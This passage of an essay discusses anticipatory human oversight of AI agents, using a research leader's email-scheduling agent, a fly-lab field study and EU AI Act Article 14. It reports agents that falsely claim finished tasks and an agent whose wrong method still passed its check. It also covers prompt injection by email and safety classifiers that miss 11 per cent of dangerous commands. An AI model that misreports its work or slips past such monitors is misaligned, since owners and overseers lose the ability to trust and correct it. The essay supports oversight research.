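The considerations cover cases that fixed rules can't, because nobody could list every exception beforehand. For example, the agent is normally allowed to turn down a journalist, but not one who has also been a collaborator for ten years.

Developers also need a way to make the agent follow the agenda. They can train it to respond to the reasons in the agenda, build a check into its decision process, or restrict it from outside, for instance with a mail account that cannot attach files from the manuscripts folder. Baum and colleagues expect a working system to combine all three. Programmers already do some of this without the theory. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing coding agents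 when they configure them and plan the work, using practices they improvise.

### One round of the cycle

The owner repeats three phases: she specifies the agenda, the agent runs, and she inspects the results. Suppose the research leader writes her first agenda on a Sunday but leaves out the line about students because it seems too obvious. As Baum and colleagues recommend, she tests the draft on last month's messages without letting the agent send anything. The replies look sensible, and on Monday she turns the agent on.

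By Friday the agent has refused 30 of 80 requests. She sorts the refusals by sender and finds that it turned down 15 of 20 students but only 15 of 60 other people. For most of the students, it recorded that the slot was full. By inspecting the refusals, she discovers a commitment she held but had never stated. She also finds a case her agenda didn't settle, in which a student needed urgent help on the day a report was due to her funder. Inspection also gives other people a chance to object. A student might tell her that ten minutes of her time before a deadline would have helped more than the hour she offered the following week.

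She now requires the agent to keep four half-hour slots free for students until the day before, rank supervision above interviews, and ask her before refusing the same student twice in a row. The next Friday she checks whether students are getting appointments and whether the reserved slots are going unused. Some checks can be more frequent, and others, such as a review with the students, might happen once a term.

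The reserved slots would have kept the agent from turning away up to four students in the first week, but she learned that she needed them only after it had turned students away. Like any weekly review, the cycle reveals an unforeseen harm only after it has happened. Its advantage is that her findings lead to changes in the agent's instructions. That is good enough for missed meetings, which she can rearrange with an apology, but a leaked manuscript can't be undone, so an owner should set tight limits on irreversible actions from the start and loosen them later.

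### What the system must allow, and a test in a fly laboratory

The cycle works only if the system meets three requirements. Articulability means that the owner can state her agenda as reasons that can outweigh or qualify one another, without reducing them to a list of rules or a single score. Inspectability means that she can compare what the agent did with the agenda, both in single actions and across many, in a form she has time to read. Modifiability means that she can change one consideration and rely on the change taking effect before the next inspection. Otherwise, she would be inspecting actions that still followed the old agenda.

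Fieldwork from the research institute Data & Society suggests that these demands are hard to meet even among experts. For *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks. Passi and Singh describe three practices: auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering it beforehand.

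Auditing uncovered an error that couldn't be seen in the results. The scientists had filmed fruit flies while a small light went on and off, and asked an agent to compare how fast the flies moved in each condition. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent would have passed. Only someone who checked its steps could tell that the answer was "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

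Reviewing the steps an agent took can be a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost American cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log. An agent's own explanation can't replace this review, because it may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it.

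A researcher referred to as Ryo relied on a simple graph of a fly's left and right leg movements for monitoring. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in turn, something has already gone wrong. This is much easier to follow than a scrolling log, but the graph didn't reveal one kind of error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that mixes them up attaches every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks fine. The team examined its agents' work after each run rather than continuously, so the example shows what a person could usefully watch, but not how well anyone would do it live.

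To steer the agent, the scientists had to decide how much to tell it. With a minimal prompt, it had to choose its own method and did slightly worse. A maximal prompt set out the intermediate steps, which made the task more expensive to run and left the scientists doing much of the thinking they had hoped to delegate. A research leader faces the same choice when she writes her agenda, because by the time she has described every kind of student request she can think of, she might have answered most of them herself.

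This evidence comes from one laboratory, whose scientists were looking for faults, unlike most users. Baum and colleagues think current systems probably fail the three demands, and that organisations should put off using agents for high-risk work until systems can meet them. They cite a study of working agents that catalogued eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41 per cent of developers often ran into this problem.

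### Where the monitoring goes

Baum and colleagues aim to provide "substantive human control without the monitoring that oversight has classically meant". If monitoring means watching each action as it happens, they succeed, since the research leader can spend Monday to Friday on other things. But she still needs monitoring control, which she exercises herself on Fridays. During the week the software keeps track for her, because an agent can ask her before refusing the same student twice only if something counts the refusals.

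So the monitoring now happens later and partly in software. Their text supports this reading, since they describe the owner's duty as "specifying, monitoring, and refining" the conditions under which the agent acts, and they match inspectability to the monitoring part of Article 14. Three of the four authors, Baum, Langer and Laux, also co-wrote *Keeping an Eye on AI*, whose broad concept of monitoring would cover her Friday inspections.

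The move has benefits. Software doesn't get tired, and Anthropic's classifier caught as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on. A person who hears from the agent twice a day is more likely to think about each question than one who has clicked through 50 of them. And if the agent waits for an answer, a slow reply does little harm, as with the German shuttle that stands still while its technical supervisor decides.

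The classifier itself also has to be checked. Willison accepts that it is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the agent in material it reads. An agent that answers email is badly exposed because any stranger can write to it. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models with the classifier on. But the attackers had designed them against an older model, and a real attacker could keep adjusting. An owner who relies on software to watch her agent should therefore regularly check a sample of what the software let through.

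The person overseeing an agent also can't count on it to know when to ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite, with Claude Code asking in only about 3 per cent of turns. They studied different users over a later period, which may explain the difference. Either way, a trigger based on the agent's own sense of uncertainty is weaker than one based on a count, such as two refusals in a row. Claude Code has a count-based trigger, which makes it go back to asking the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

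### Control on paper

Baum and colleagues themselves raise the objection that an agenda, a log of inspections and a list of revisions can make an organisation look in control when it isn't. The organisation could hold its inspection every Friday, file the record and change nothing.

They reply that their approach makes such theatre easier to recognise. An agenda of reasons looks different from a compliance form, and comparing a week's refusals with that agenda is different from noting that someone opened the log. The owner is also accountable for harm, however tidy her paperwork. They admit that none of this prevents the illusion.

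The reply is fair, but it relies on someone else to do the recognising, and an outsider may see only the paperwork. Their own definition of tracking suggests a better test. If the agent really follows the agenda, changing the agenda should change what the agent does. An auditor could reverse the priority of students and journalists in a copy of the system, run it on old messages and see whether the refusals change. She could also plant a run of bad refusals to test whether the owner's inspections find them. An owner with 50 inspections on file and no revisions may have an excellent agent, but she should expect to be asked whether her inspections would catch a bad refusal.

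### Who has to answer

Suppose the agenda was sound and the leader inspected it faithfully, but the agent exposed a collaborator's confidential draft through a kind of exchange that nobody had seen before. The leader did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen the exposure. On Matthias's view, this would be a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues say she is still answerable, meaning she owes the collaborator an explanation and a justification. They call this strict moral answerability, an idea they take from their co-author Maximilian Kiener. "Strict" comes from law, where a strict offence requires no intention, recklessness or negligence.

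The leader can be answerable for a harm without being to blame for it. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify what happened, by showing that it wasn't wrong, nor excuse it, by showing that it was wrong but that blaming her would be unfair. She might also reply that the harm lay outside her role or that her agent didn't cause it. If none of these answers is true, she can at least acknowledge the harm and apologise.

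The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to avoid, and the leader had no opportunity to stop an exchange she couldn't foresee. Kiener replies that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general, and that her reasons for taking them also counted against this leak. This seems right for harms that her role obliges her to guard against. It works less well as the harm becomes stranger, since at some point no precaution she could have taken would have been relevant.

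Who answers depends on what went wrong.

| What happened | Who answers |
|---|---|
| The agenda and inspections were reasonable, but harm occurred anyway | The owner, without blame |
| The owner wrote a careless agenda or skipped inspections | The owner, who may also be to blame |
| The system could not put the agenda into effect, or the agent did not follow it | The provider |

More than one row can apply. If the leader had forbidden the agent to send manuscripts and it sent one anyway, the provider would be fully responsible for the agent's failure to follow the instruction, and the leader would still be fully responsible to the collaborator whose work she was supposed to protect. Baum and colleagues therefore think the real risk is having too many responsible people, which they consider easier to manage than having too few.

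A defender of Matthias could say that this closes the gap by lowering the standard. There may still be nobody to blame for the leak, as Matthias argued, and an explanation doesn't restore the collaborator's secret. Baum and colleagues accept that compensation is a separate question. Still, the collaborator is better off knowing whom to ask, and a leader who expects to explain herself has a reason to read the log. The account does not yet cover several owners or several agents acting together. This is a serious omission because a journalist may soon have an agent too, and the two agents would arrange the interview.

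### Agents under Article 14

Baum and colleagues argue that Article 14 of the EU AI Act can accommodate all this. They match inspectability to the overseer's ability to understand and monitor the system, and articulability to her ability to interpret its output. Modifiability, the triggers and the outside restrictions support her power to override or stop the system.

Gardhouse and colleagues are much more doubtful. They argue that the article assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse what it does, which is hard to achieve with agents. An automatic shutdown works only if somebody has foreseen the event that should trigger it, but agents work in situations that nobody has foreseen. Some actions can't be reversed because there is no safe state to return to. A company that builds an agent on another company's model may also lack the information about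 that model needed to make oversight possible.

Their point about real time reads more into the article than its wording requires, since "duly monitor" could also cover logs and regular reviews. Their point about reversal is stronger. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, but it gives sending an email to a customer as an example, and a correspondence agent spends most of its time on such emails. Holding outgoing mail for 20 minutes would help, because the leader or a piece of software could still stop a message, although she would have to know that it needed stopping.

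*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a human reviewer technically complies with Article 14 but defeats its purpose. It may not even comply technically, because the article requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and a reviewer who catches one dangerous command in seven is hardly overseeing it effectively. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) holds that the article instead calls for deciding case by case how closely a person should be involved, and that no existing system for controlling agents as they run can make that decision.

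Baum and colleagues claim that anticipatory oversight fits the text, and Gardhouse and colleagues claim that providers will struggle to build agents that comply with it. These claims can both be true. If they are, some agents should stay out of high-risk work for now, which Baum and colleagues accept. Baum and colleagues leave open whether using such an agent anyway would break the law, since Article 14 ties the measures to the risk and the context.

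Researchers disagree more sharply about the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, Article 26 requires deployers to do little more than observe passively and suspend the system if a risk appears, and does not oblige them to carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified. Baum and colleagues think that writing and revising the agenda could fall under the deployer's duty to follow the instructions for use. If those instructions told a university to write an agenda and inspect the results every week, it would be hard to argue that ignoring them was proper use. But a deployer that rewrites an agent's agenda extensively might count as having substantially modified the system, and would then take on the provider's duties as well, though nobody yet knows how much rewriting that would take.

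These questions will not arise for many agents, because Article 14 covers only high-risk systems and most office work is not on the list of high-risk uses. The research leader's agent would probably not breach the article even if it neglected her students for years. If she also used it to sort applications for a research post, that would count as recruitment, which is on the list, and the article would apply from December 2027.
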